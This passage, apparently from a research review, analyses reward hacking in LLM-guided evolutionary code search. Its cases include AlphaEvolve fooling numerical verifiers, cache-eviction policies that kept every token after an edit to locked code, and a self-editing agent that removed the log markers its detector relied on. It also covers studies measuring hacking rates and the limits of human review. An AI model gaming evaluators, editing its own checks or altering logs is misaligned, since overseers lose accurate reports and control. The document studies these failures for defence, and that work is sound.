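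### AlphaEvolve and approximate verifiers

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in their verifiers instead of finding genuine solutions. The clearest example comes from the failed first attempt that led them to search mode. They wanted a function f that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself, for every shift t between 0 and 1. In simplified form, the score was

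min over t of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

Mathematicians already had a function that scores about 0.37, and they had proved that no function can score more than 0.411.

The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and the search could propose any function. The search always eventually found a highly irregular function whose integrals the evaluator estimated wrongly, resulting in an impossibly high score.

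For example, suppose a function equals 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, except for a spike 0.001 wide where it equals 1,001. The area under it is 2, but an estimate from a few hundred evenly spaced points may miss the spike and give 1. Because the score divides by the square of the area, this error alone would make the score four times too high.

This exploit was easy to notice because it produced scores above a proven limit. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with limited height and a fixed step width. A computer can integrate these exactly, so a function's behavior between sample points could no longer inflate its score.

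Checks at sample points left other loopholes. For example, the function (x − 0.5)² − 0.00000001 is negative only within 0.0001 of x = 0.5. A check at points 0.001 apart can miss that interval and wrongly pass the function as never negative. Georgiev and colleagues also mention loopholes in set-ups that relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

The researchers compared a fast verifier with a slow one on a problem known as an uncertainty principle. The score depended on the last point at which a function changes sign. The best functions touch zero without crossing it at up to twelve places beyond that point, and a small rounding error at any of them could hide a crossing and make the result look better than it is. The fast verifier used ordinary rounded numbers, and they called it "leaky". The slow one used exact fractions. For a related problem about packing spheres, they needed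 exact fractions and extra digits to define the verifier at all.

The researchers also checked some results by a second method. In a problem about overlapping triangles, the evaluator calculated the area with a geometry library, and they then re-estimated it from densely sampled points. In a problem about polynomials, the evaluator tested a limited number of points during the search, and they checked the winners on more points afterwards.

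Sometimes the score was accurate but rewarded useless results. Georgiev and colleagues looked for a counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture, an inequality about networks. They knew that constant functions satisfy it with exact equality, which is as close as a function can come to breaking the inequality without being a counterexample. So they penalized functions that were nearly constant.

An unexpected result can also mean that the researchers were wrong. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, they thought they knew exactly which inequalities were true and asked AlphaEvolve to rule out the rest, but it ruled out fewer than they expected. They looked at its polynomials and realised that they had overlooked the problem's condition that the roots must add up to zero. They then conjectured two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

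### Cache policies that kept everything

When a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache. For long prompts, this cache can take up more memory than the model itself, so engineers look for policies that discard most of it with little harm to the model's answers. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for such policies.

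The score was the model's accuracy on RULER, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and use information in a long text. The intended goal was high accuracy with a small cache. In the hardest setting, a policy had to discard 88% of the tokens, leaving about 490 of 4,096.

In one experiment, Poudel and colleagues ran the search four times, for 500 iterations each, to find policies for choosing which tokens to keep in a model's cache. Two runs produced policies that scored 95.6 in the hardest setting, compared with 95.7 for the model with its full cache and about 70 for the best established policies. The researchers found it suspicious that a policy could discard 88% of the cache with almost no drop in score, so they checked which tokens the two policies kept and found that both kept all of them.

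A policy first scores each token. In the original program, the next line moved the k best tokens to the end of the list and selected them with `[-k:]`. A mutation deleted `[-k:]`, so the line returned the whole list in a different order. The evaluator accepted any list without checking its length against the limit.

Poudel and colleagues then added a check on the number of tokens and made the evaluator reject any policy that breaks the limit instead of scoring it. They also restored the missing characters in the two policies and retested them. One scored 68.2, close to the established policies, and the other scored 27.0, worse than all of them. Once a policy keeps every token, how it ranks them has no effect on the result, so selection no longer favors good rankings over bad ones. Similarly, Promptbreeder's prompts drifted into nonsense when the worked examples determined the score.

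A longer run, of 1,500 iterations, failed in almost the same way. Comments in its starting program marked only the scoring rule as open to editing, so the function that applied the limit was supposed to be locked. At iteration 1,073 the best policy discarded 83% of the tokens and scored 90.7, within about half a point of the project's best policy. By iteration 1,264 a new top policy had reached 95.6, but its code was missing the same five characters, this time from the locked function.

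OpenEvolve did not enforce the comments marking the editable block and applied edits anywhere in the file. Poudel and colleagues blame the same unchecked limit for both failures, so the token-count check cannot have been working during the long run. They discarded the later policy and reported the one from iteration 1,073. They also proposed that OpenEvolve reject edits outside the marked block and tell the language model about the restriction.

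The published policy came from a separate, short run that started from a carefully designed program. Evolution changed two of the program's three weights and raised its score from about 91.2 to 91.4. The exploit, which took only one deletion, raised the score far more than this legitimate improvement did.

### Loose rules, measuring errors and write access

Three kinds of weakness recur in these cases. The specification may be loose enough that an unwanted result satisfies every rule the evaluator enforces, the measurement may be wrong, or a variant may be able to alter the code or data the measurement depends on.

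| Search | What the selected variant did | Weakness | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI CUDA Engineer | Avoided the check on its answers | Error in the evaluation code | Outside users ran the kernels |
| DGM, agent 114 | Removed the markers that the detector needed | Write access to the log | Researchers read the code changes |
| AlphaEvolve, overlap problem | Misled the numerical integration | Measuring error | The score was impossible |
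| Cache policies, 500 iterations | Kept every token | Loose specification | The score matched the full cache |
| Cache policies, 1,500 iterations | Kept every token by changing locked code | Loose specification and write access | The score matched the full cache |

The cache policies' accuracy was real, since a model that keeps its whole cache does score 95.6. A more precise accuracy test would only have confirmed the number. The evaluator lacked a rule about the size of the cache. In the overlap problem, by contrast, the formula expressed what the mathematicians wanted, but the computer calculated its value incorrectly.

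Agent 114 changed the log that the checking functions read, without touching the functions themselves, which were hidden from it. This is a particular problem with agents that edit their own code, because that code includes the logging. Hiding or locking the checking functions does not help much if the agent still produces the log they read. A record of tool calls kept outside the agent's code would have been harder to alter.

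The AI CUDA Engineer case fits more than one category. The check was faulty, and the fault mattered because the kernels could reach memory that the evaluator was also using.

Adding test cases to the same evaluator would not have exposed any of these exploits. The cache policies scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, although the search had used only part of it. Agent 114 would have passed a hundred new tasks as easily as three, because it no longer wrote markers on any task. To find each exploit, someone had to measure something else or look at the code.

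### Accident, selection or intent

Karl Sims's falling creatures came from random mutations, which could not aim at the loophole. But a language model may see the goal, the instructions and sometimes the scoring code, and it could in principle write an exploit because it expects a higher score. Descriptions of these cases often suggest that the model did this. Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve "figured out a way to cheat", and Sakana AI wants to prevent the model from "attempting to cheat".

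Accident and selection are enough to explain what happened with the cache policies. Leaving out `[-k:]` is a mistake a human programmer could easily make. If a language model makes it by accident in one mutation out of 720, about half of all 500-iteration runs will contain it at least once, as will seven out of eight 1,500-iteration runs. Poudel and colleagues found it in two out of four shorter runs and in the one long run that finished. This is only a rough check, because the real accident rate is unknown and a mutation also has to survive in the population. But it shows that even a rare slip can win in most long runs, because selection will keep it as soon as it appears.

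Other edits from the long run also suggest that the language model disabled the limit by accident. Early on, a mutation outside the permitted block cut a data structure from 22 fields to 5. The model seems to have edited locked code more than once, and selection favoured the edit that happened to disable the limit. The model ran without a reasoning step, so it left no written plan that could show what the edit was meant to do.

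It is less clear whether the model had been told that part of the file was off limits. Poudel and colleagues say the default prompt never mentioned this. But the model received the whole program, including the comments that marked the permitted block, and elsewhere in the paper they describe the prompt as asking for changes to that block. Even if the instructions were clear, breaking them would not show an intent to remove the limit, because models also break instructions by mistake.

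The DGM experiment provides the strongest hint that such gaming is more than accidental. The agent removed the markers despite an explicit instruction not to change them. Such gaming was also more common when agents could see the checking functions, which suggests that the models used information about the check.

Both observations have other explanations. The instruction told the model that the markers mattered, but not necessarily how the detector used them. Replacing text markers with a structured log is a common way to tidy up code, and the comment in agent 114's code describes the change that way. A model that can see the checking functions may edit the code around them more. Some of those edits will break the detector, and selection will keep the ones that do. The model could also have proposed an exploit knowingly, and the published results don't tell these possibilities apart. To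 distinguish them, researchers could ask the model for many edits without selecting among them, and compare how often it removes the markers when it can and cannot see the check.

It is also unclear how AlphaEvolve arrived at its irregular functions. The language model's proposals may have reflected knowledge of weaknesses in numerical integration, or it may have proposed thousands of functions until some exploited a weakness by chance. Georgiev and colleagues report only that the search always found such functions eventually, which would happen either way. Sakana AI's correction about the CUDA kernels doesn't establish which process occurred in its system either.

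A person who uses the winning variant is no better off if the exploit was accidental than if it was deliberate. Intent matters more after the exploit is fixed. A new check may prevent a rare slip from recurring for a long time, but a model that understands the scoring and aims at it may quickly produce another exploit that is better hidden.

### Why these cases cannot show how often it happens

A defender of automated search could argue that people caught the exploits in all of these cases. Zhang and colleagues, Poudel and colleagues, and Georgiev and colleagues found them in their own searches and published them. The defender could add that large exploits tend to be easy to notice and small ones do little damage.

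Sakana AI had already announced its speed-ups when outside users found a flaw in them, which they could do only because the company had published the kernels. A business that evolves code for its own use may have no outside users to check it.

Several of the other exploits were also unusually easy to spot. The overlap problem had a proven maximum, and the uncompressed model's performance was a natural upper limit for the cache policies. Agent 114 reached the highest possible score after two modifications.

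In the cache experiments, a large exploit could still have looked believable. ChunkKV, an established policy, scores 69.2 when it keeps 12% of the tokens and 90.8 when it keeps 25%. Before Poudel and colleagues added their check, a mutation could have made a policy keep 25% instead of 12% without breaking any rule that the evaluator enforced. With ChunkKV's ranking, the policy would have appeared to gain 21.6 points. A score of 90.8 is well below the full cache's 95.7, so it might have looked like an excellent new policy.

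These cases, like the early ones that Lehman and colleagues collected, cannot show what share of winning variants game their scores. Less striking exploits may go unnoticed, and researchers who fix a loophole early in a project may not think it worth publishing. Estimating that share would require examining the winners from a sample of runs, whether or not their scores look suspicious.

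## What large samples of search runs show was selected

People found the exploits in the previous section because a score looked suspicious or because they decided to read the code. In 2026 several groups instead examined hundreds or thousands of runs, whether or not the results looked odd. Their figures for how often a search goes wrong range from zero to 84%, mostly because the groups count different things.

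### Gains that vanish in a more realistic test

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, is by four researchers at Weco AI, a company that develops automated research agents. They gave an agent working code and a public score to improve. At each of 100 steps, a language model edited an earlier version of the code, the agent ran the public test, and a tree search used the scores to choose which version to edit next. The researchers then scored the results on a private test that the agent had never seen. The same four researchers later reprinted the full study in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), alongside a larger one.

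Forty-three tasks came from KernelBench, where the aim is to make a GPU kernel faster. The public score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. Another ten tasks came from ALE-Bench, a collection of contest problems in scheduling, packing and similar subjects. Their public score used a limited set of test cases, and their private score used the full hidden set. Each of three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) ran three times on every task in each of five configurations, for a total of 2,385 runs.

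A run counted as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one did not. This happened in 73.8% of KernelBench runs and 46.8% of ALE-Bench runs, pooled across five configurations, four of which included an attempt to reduce hacking. In the plain configuration, the rates were 78.5% and 44.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of the three models on KernelBench (84.0%) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3%), so neither benchmark is good evidence of which model is more honest.

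On KernelBench the gap between public and private success also widened during the search. The share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The gap probably stays below 73.8% because a difference between two success rates is not the same as the hacking rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that early steps find most of the legitimate gains and later ones increasingly select exploits. But the gap could also widen without the search ever replacing a good kernel with a bad one. A kernel can't count as hacked until it beats the original in the public test, and after 10 steps many kernels presumably hadn't. If the kernels that succeed later mostly make no difference to training, they would widen the gap. Following individual runs would show how often the search replaced a good kernel with a bad one.

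### What the definition counts

The definition does not separate gaming from overfitting. ALE-Bench's private test applies the same scoring to more cases, so a gain that disappears there is due to overfitting or luck. The study equates hacking with overfitting on these tasks. An exploit that worked on every case would raise both scores and so would not be counted.

The KernelBench test is closer to the intended goal, because people want fast kernels to train models. It can therefore catch gaming, but it also flags other things. The study mentions kernels that disable gradients, which exploit a gap in the public test and are useless for training, and kernels that work only for a narrow set of input shapes, which is overfitting. A real improvement can also count as hacking if it is too small to show. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time and the search makes it 1.5 times as fast, training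 speeds up by about 0.7%. Ordinary variation in timing could hide that gain and bring the measured private speed-up to 1.0 or less, which the rule classes as hacking.

The 73.8% figure is good evidence that isolated speed tests predict training speed poorly, but much weaker evidence of how many kernels were exploits.

### Asking the model to review its own search

In the other four configurations, the model sometimes stopped to review the search, including the code changes and their public scores. It had to judge whether the search was exploiting quirks of the benchmark, and a warning went into the prompts for later edits, but the scoring stayed the same.

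| When the model reviewed the search | KernelBench hacking rate | ALE-Bench hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On KernelBench, two of the four schedules cut the rate by 17 to 19 points. Each figure comes from 387 runs, and chance would rarely produce such a drop if the runs were independent, but runs on the same task are not independent. It is also hard to see why about 15 reviews per run should help when 10 or 20 do not, and Zhao and colleagues say only that the effect is sensitive to the schedule. On ALE-Bench, reviewing every new record raised the rate by 20 points, in 90 runs on ten problems.

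The difference between the two sets of tasks may arise because a reviewer can spot a line of code that disables gradients, while a scheduling heuristic that happens to suit the public cases looks like any other heuristic. Whatever the reason, anyone relying on this intervention would need to measure it again on their own tasks.

### Incomplete programs and outright exploits

Zhao and colleagues got closer to separating gaming from overfitting in their larger study, because they also inspected the programs. Each of the 30 tasks in their benchmark, SpecBench, requires a complete program, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run visible tests of individual features, while hidden tests combine those features as the specification says real users will. In about 2,000 runs, agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did far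 worse on the hidden ones, and the largest gaps between the two results grew with program size.

Deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent had written features separately and they did not work together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows could not find columns from a joined table. That program was unfinished in a way the visible tests couldn't detect, which is reward hacking only in a loose sense.

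These gaps also appeared without selection. One of the three search methods repeatedly edits the latest version and returns the last one, regardless of score. With Claude Code as the agent, it left a gap of 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores, the same range as the two methods that do select. With other agents the choice of method mattered more, but no method was consistently best. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from how models write code to fit the tests they have.

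Selection can still make the result worse. In one run on the C compiler task, an early version was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of visible tests and 43% of hidden ones. The search kept a later version that looked up stored answers to the visible tests and passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones.

### How many winners had not done the task

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, checked whether the best program from each of 600 logged runs had done its job, usually by running it again, and counted the outright failures. There were 40 runs for each combination of three evolutionary methods and five tasks, and GPT-5 Mini wrote the mutations.

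| Task | What the scorer accepted | Winners that did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | Placing 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Broadcasting data between cloud regions | Delivering nothing | 2 of 113 |
| Broadcasting data between cloud regions | Misreporting the price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving language models | Answering 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles in a square | Nothing improper | 0 of 120 |
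| Spreading points in a triangle | Nothing improper | 0 of 120 |

That makes 29 out of 593 winners, or about 5%. The average matters less than the variation between tasks, which ranged from 0% on the two geometry problems, where the evaluator fully checks the output, to 18% on the serving task. These figures are minimums because the researchers looked only for particular failures.

Even a small share of exploits among the winning programs can determine the final result. People usually run a search several times and keep the highest-scoring program, and a program that skips most of the work can score far above any legitimate one. Only three of the 120 transaction schedulers were exploits, but the top one scored five times the baseline, so anyone choosing among all 120 by score would have picked it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit.

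When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the mutations, the same audit found no exploits among 118 winning transaction schedulers. Three winners on the broadcasting task misreported their price.

### What kinds of edits the searches made

Even when a winning program's score is legitimate, it can come from something less interesting than a new idea. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected complete records of 121 runs in the EvoTrace dataset. The runs used four frameworks: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA (here evolving code rather than prompts) and EvoX, which changes its search strategy as it goes. Five language models wrote the mutations. The 16 tasks were six mathematical constructions and ten ALE-Bench problems. Each run lasted 100 steps, and together the runs produced 10,672 distinct programs.

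The researchers read a sample of edits and grouped them into nine types:

| Type of edit | What it does |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes numbers, such as a step size |
| Local refinement | Adjusts an existing routine |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core part of the algorithm |
| Composition | Adds a new component beside the existing ones |
| Efficiency | Gets the same output with less computation |
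| Bug fix | Corrects a fault |
| Pruning | Removes a component |
| Refactor | Reorganises the code without changing its behaviour |
| External dependency | Adds or removes a software library |

A language model then labelled every edit, usually with more than one type. The first author labelled 200 of the edits without seeing the model's answers, and their labels matched the model's exactly on 74.5% of them.

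Tuning numbers was the most common type of edit, but not the most likely to raise the score. Edits that added or removed a library had 3.6 times the odds of an improvement, compared with 1.6 for efficiency edits and 1.55 for architectural changes. The library figure is uncertain because it is based on only 104 edits and this was the only type on which the model and the human did not agree well.

Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most of the edits in these searches were not the most useful kinds. Data in their appendix complicate this conclusion. Tuning, the most common kind of edit, was 1.32 times as frequent among edits that set a new record for the run as among all edits, and 1.27 times as frequent among the ancestors of the final winner. Efficiency edits were also overrepresented, with ratios of 1.49 among records and 1.42 among ancestors. Tuning may be overrepresented partly because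 a new algorithm often improves on a weak parent without beating the best program so far, while small numerical changes to the best program sometimes beat it.

The amount of tuning also depends on how the model writes its edits. On one contest problem, 20% of the code lines that DeepSeek's reasoning model changed were previously deleted lines with different numbers. The share fell to 2% when the model had to write out the whole program instead of a patch. Gemini 3 Flash reached 44% on that problem. If a search mostly retunes constants, researchers could try changing the edit format before blaming the selection rule.

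### Deleted lines that come back

When the researchers read the records, they repeatedly saw deleted lines return. In one run, a line that set a cooling rate to 0.99992 was deleted, restored a few steps later, then deleted and restored again. The researchers then searched for such lines automatically and found that, in the median run, about 30% of added lines restored something deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five steps before. This share rose during the run in 118 of 121 cases.

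The main text describes the restored lines behind the 30% as identical to the deleted ones, but according to the appendix, the rate also includes lines with changed numbers, comments or spacing. Some repetition is inevitable, because the rule as described would count a line that holds only a closing bracket. Chance matches should also become more frequent as deleted lines accumulate during a run.

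Even so, the cooling-rate example is plainly wasted work, and it fits Gurkan and colleagues' finding that chains of mutations by a language model keep returning to a few programs. A model that isn't shown the earlier changes in a lineage will tend to repeat them. Pelleriti and colleagues proposed showing the model the history of deletions but did not test this.

The lineage from the starting program to the winner was short, with a median length of 4 on contest problems and 6 on mathematical ones, so about 95 of every 100 programs were not ancestors of the winner. Pelleriti and colleagues call these programs dead branches, though some probably helped indirectly, since these frameworks can show the model other programs besides the parent. A winner only four to six edits from the start has had little opportunity to accumulate improvements.

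### Repeating the breakthroughs

Pelleriti and colleagues built EvoReplay, a tool that restores any point in a saved run, to test how much a record score depended on a lucky mutation. For each of 36 moments when a search set a new record, they sent the same prompt to a model ten more times. The resulting programs nearly always ran but almost never reproduced the original program. In the median case, they reached 76% of its score.

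This does not establish the researchers' conclusion that the gain is broadly reproducible from the same prompt, because they compare the replays with the record and not with its parent. If the parent scores 0.90 and the record scores 1.00, a replay that scores 0.76 is worse than the parent. In one of their examples, the replays reached 96% of the record's score, yet the researchers label this a return to the parent.

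Replays should score lower on average anyway, because a record is one of the better draws. Records on the mathematical problems are still valid if luck helped produce them, but a single run is weak evidence of how good a framework is.

### Tuning an earlier program instead

EvoReplay also tests how much numerical tuning alone could have improved 36 programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems. A language model picked out up to eight adjustable numbers in each program. Bayesian optimisation, a standard tuning method, then had 24 trials per program to find better values. This improved 22 programs, left 8 unchanged and made 6 worse.

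The researchers compared 15 tuned programs with the final winners of their evolutionary runs. Tuning matched or beat the winner in 13 cases. The largest difference was on a problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Evolution reached 0.521 in 100 steps, while tuning a program from the middle of the same run reached 0.886.

Some of the adjustable numbers set how many steps the program takes, so part of the improvement may come from letting it compute for longer within the evaluator's limits. The comparison also covers only mathematical tasks. Even so, it gives the clearest answer so far on retuned constants. On these problems, the later part of an evolutionary run made real gains, but 24 trials of retuning constants without a language model could usually replace it.

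### Winners rescored on private tests

Pelleriti and colleagues could check for overfitting on the contest problems because ALE-Bench has a private test set. They rescored 30 run-problem pairs. From the start to the end of the run, both the public and private scores improved in 9 pairs, the public score rose but the private score fell in another 9, and the private score did not change in the remaining 12.

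Most of the changes were tiny, and a loss of a single rating point counted as overfitting. Only six were large:

| Problem | Framework | Change in private rating points |
|---|---|---|
| ahc015 | ShinkaEvolve | +2,194 |
| ahc026 | OpenEvolve | +1,735 |
| ahc024 | OpenEvolve | +1,606 |
| ahc027 | GEPA | −489 |
| ahc024 | ShinkaEvolve | −1,610 |
| ahc046 | OpenEvolve | −1,995 |

On ahc024, one framework's private score rose about as much as another's fell, although the public score had risen for both. A rise in the public score did not predict even the direction of a large change in the private score. OpenEvolve appears among both the gains and the losses, so the table does not rank the frameworks. The paper reports that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by its own counts three did, with EvoX at 3 of 8, OpenEvolve at 3 of 9 and ShinkaEvolve at 2 of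 6. The discrepancy matters little with samples this small.

### Whether the search needs to evolve anything

Short lineages and replaceable late gains are reasons to try simpler methods. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two of them. Independent sampling asks a model for a program many times and keeps the best. Sequential sampling produces a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran, and asks for another batch. Neither method favors high-scoring programs as parents. Risi works at Sakana AI, which built ShinkaEvolve, and Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there, so neither had an obvious reason to make it look bad.

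Each method was tested on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, using Gemini 2.5 models and a budget of $20 per problem. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. The table shows the range of results on five of the problems, and higher is better in every row. AlphaEvolve's budget was probably much larger.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
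|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |

These results include only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a few could easily reverse in repeat runs. The prompt and the formulation of the problem mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve matched the known circle packing record in all three runs when the prompt was full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, every method reached 0.3521, and every method improved to 0.3482 after the researchers restated the problem so that the search covered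 more functions.

Gideoni and colleagues also had the methods design scaffolds for competition maths, where luck decided the winners. Each method scored a candidate by running it three times on the problems. When the researchers rescored the chosen scaffolds with ten runs each, accuracy on the same problems fell, as the best-of-80 calculation would predict, and ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling did equally well. On new problems, the scaffolds from every search method did worse than one that people could write in minutes, which asks the model five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

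Papers that compare evolutionary search with independent sampling usually give each method the same number of candidate programs. Oved and colleagues point out that this gives evolution more tokens, because a mutation prompt contains the parent and other earlier programs, while a fresh sample needs only the task description. In their logs, one evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and one independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. They therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens, which gave sampling about six times as many attempts.

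Evolution then scored at most 5% higher than sampling in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, and slightly lower in one of those 12. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn triangle problem, evolution scored 23 to 28% higher. The pattern was similar with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the two geometry tasks.

The switch to tokens contributed less to this result than the paper's title suggests. After the audit, evolution's average advantage was 9% with equal numbers of candidates and 7% with equal tokens. Removing the exploits had a much larger effect. On transaction scheduling, it cut the best method's lead from a factor of five to 3% before the switch to tokens.

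The same data also support a reasonable case for evolution. Scores from evolution were still rising at the end of the comparison, while those from sampling had nearly leveled off, and the comparison used only about a fifth of the evolutionary logs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution was ahead by 30% on average over three systems tasks, even with equal tokens, and by more than 50% on the broadcasting task. Oved and colleagues accept that the value of evolution depends on the model as well as the task.

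Tokens are also not always the main expense. AlphaEvolve's developers were willing to spend about 100 hours of computing on one variant, which would make six times as many attempts unaffordable. In such cases, it is fairer to compare methods using an equal number of candidates. In mathematics, a margin of 1% can separate a new record from an old one, so a small advantage may be worth the extra expense.

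None of these comparisons covers agents that edit their own code, where the evidence for keeping and building on earlier variants is stronger. DGM gained 3 points without its archive and 30 with it. For ordinary programs, drawing a few hundred independent samples is a first step that takes little compute. If editing the best of them keeps raising the score, as on the Heilbronn problem, evolution is probably worth the extra compute.

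### Traits that no score measures

Selection can also change things that nobody scores. Over a median run on EvoTrace's mathematical tasks, for example, the best program became a third longer and ended up with 1.7 times as many numbers, which makes it harder to read. More worryingly, an agent could become less safe while its score improves. Such drift is called misevolution, after *Your Agent May Misevolve* by Shao and colleagues, which Pelleriti and colleagues cite on emergent risks in self-evolving agents.

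Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, found that one trait the search did not score improved along a lineage of agents. Their system, AIDE², rewrites a research agent's code, tests each new version on a range of machine learning and programming tasks, and keeps it if its score on hidden data is the best so far. In eight days it produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The researchers then gave three agents from the lineage a kind of task not used in selection, speeding up GPU kernels, and counted how often a public speed-up failed to carry over to model training.

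| Agent | Cases of reward hacking, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| After 47 rewrites | 39% |
| After 85 rewrites | 32% |
| Weco AI's own human-designed agent | 39% |

The drop from 55% to 32% is a difference of nine cases, from 21 to 12. That is about twice the standard error if the cases are independent, but they may not be, because the researchers tried kernels in more than one kind of model. The final agent leads the human-designed one by only three cases. Two other complete runs also produced improved agents, but the paper gives no hacking rates for them.

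Srikanth and colleagues emphasise that the system never optimised for less hacking. This is true of the kernel tasks, but hacking was still related to the score. The research agents worked towards public scores and selection used private ones, so an agent that overfitted to its public scores was at a disadvantage throughout. The result is better evidence for scoring on hidden data than for the idea that unscored traits improve on their own.

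The experiment also lacks a control for the effect of the mutations themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them, and its rewrites might have made the agent more careful even if the system had accepted them at random. For instance, the final agent's prompts include a reminder that a private test will decide the score and a request for robust solutions. Comparing the lineage with a chain of rewrites accepted at random would show how much selection added. Traits such as refusing harmful requests or staying within permissions, which this experiment did not measure, would need the same kind of comparison.

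Two of the final agent's other features show how little can be inferred about a change's purpose from its acceptance. One was a rule to avoid choosing solutions that scored well by luck. It stayed in the agent, but when the researchers replayed it on later runs, it had never changed a choice. The other was a patch to the evaluation. The hidden scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the agent added code to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But the patch shows that an agent's own code could change how its hidden tests ran, and selection would just as readily have kept a patch that inflated the score.

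## Safeguards and human review when generations pass unread

If a person had to approve every variant, an evolutionary search could run no faster than that person could read. How much this would slow the search depends on how long each cycle takes, which can be seconds or hours.

Program searches are usually fast. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on ten problems in computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions. A run of 100 iterations took between one and eight hours, or between 36 seconds and about five minutes per program. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, in which a coding agent spends eight or nine minutes writing, testing and correcting each program. With four agents working at once, Vesper still produced about 450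 programs in 17 hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve can run for several days and produce tens of thousands of programs. DGM is much slower, taking about two weeks to produce 80 agents.

The cycle time for prompts depends mainly on how many model calls run in parallel. Promptbreeder needs 200 calls to score a prompt, two for each of 100 questions. At five seconds per call, that takes about 17 minutes if the calls run one after another, but ten seconds if all the questions run at once.

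The last column of this table assumes that a person reads each variant in five minutes:

| Search | Variants | Length of run | One new variant every | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, fastest runs | 100 | 1 hour | 36 seconds | 8 hours |
| Cheng and colleagues, slowest run | 100 | 8 hours | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| Vesper | 450 | 17 hours | 2 minutes | 38 hours |
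| AlphaEvolve, if it produces 30,000 programs in five days | 30,000 | 5 days | 14 seconds | 2,500 hours |
| DGM | 80 | 2 weeks | 4 hours | 7 hours |

At five minutes each, the 10,672 programs in EvoTrace would take about 889 hours to read, or 22 working weeks. Five minutes is optimistic for AlphaEvolve's programs, which are often thousands of lines long. But DGM's output is small enough to read in full. Even at an hour per agent, one engineer could read all 80 in two working weeks, which is how long the run took.

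### Where people step in

People write the evaluator before a run, inspect the winner after it, and revise the evaluator before the next one. Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this process while building an interface for AlphaEvolve. They worked with experts inside the company for nine months, then gave the interface to 11 outside mathematicians for three months.

The internal experts usually had a clear mathematical objective, but they spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead the search to valid solutions. The 11 mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each. One of them typically began with short runs and changed the set-up several times before starting a run of several days.

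One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes as possible. The search stalled because incomplete solutions earned no credit. Counting the sliced edges would have fixed that, but the mathematician pointed out that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. The team suggested a partial score with a high penalty for each unsliced edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions but complete ones would still score higher.

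During long runs, users tended to check in once a day or less. They looked at the score chart and pictures of the constructions, because reading a program of more than 1,000 lines was an inefficient way to judge progress. Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure in these experiments. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". One program created its own type of list and redefined "length" for it. A language model checked each set-up for known loopholes before the run and caught many of them, but new exploits still appeared.

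The study relies on interviews, messages and logs, and it does not count the exploits or how many the users missed. The participants also had no strict limit on computing, which makes it easier to abandon a bad run and start again.

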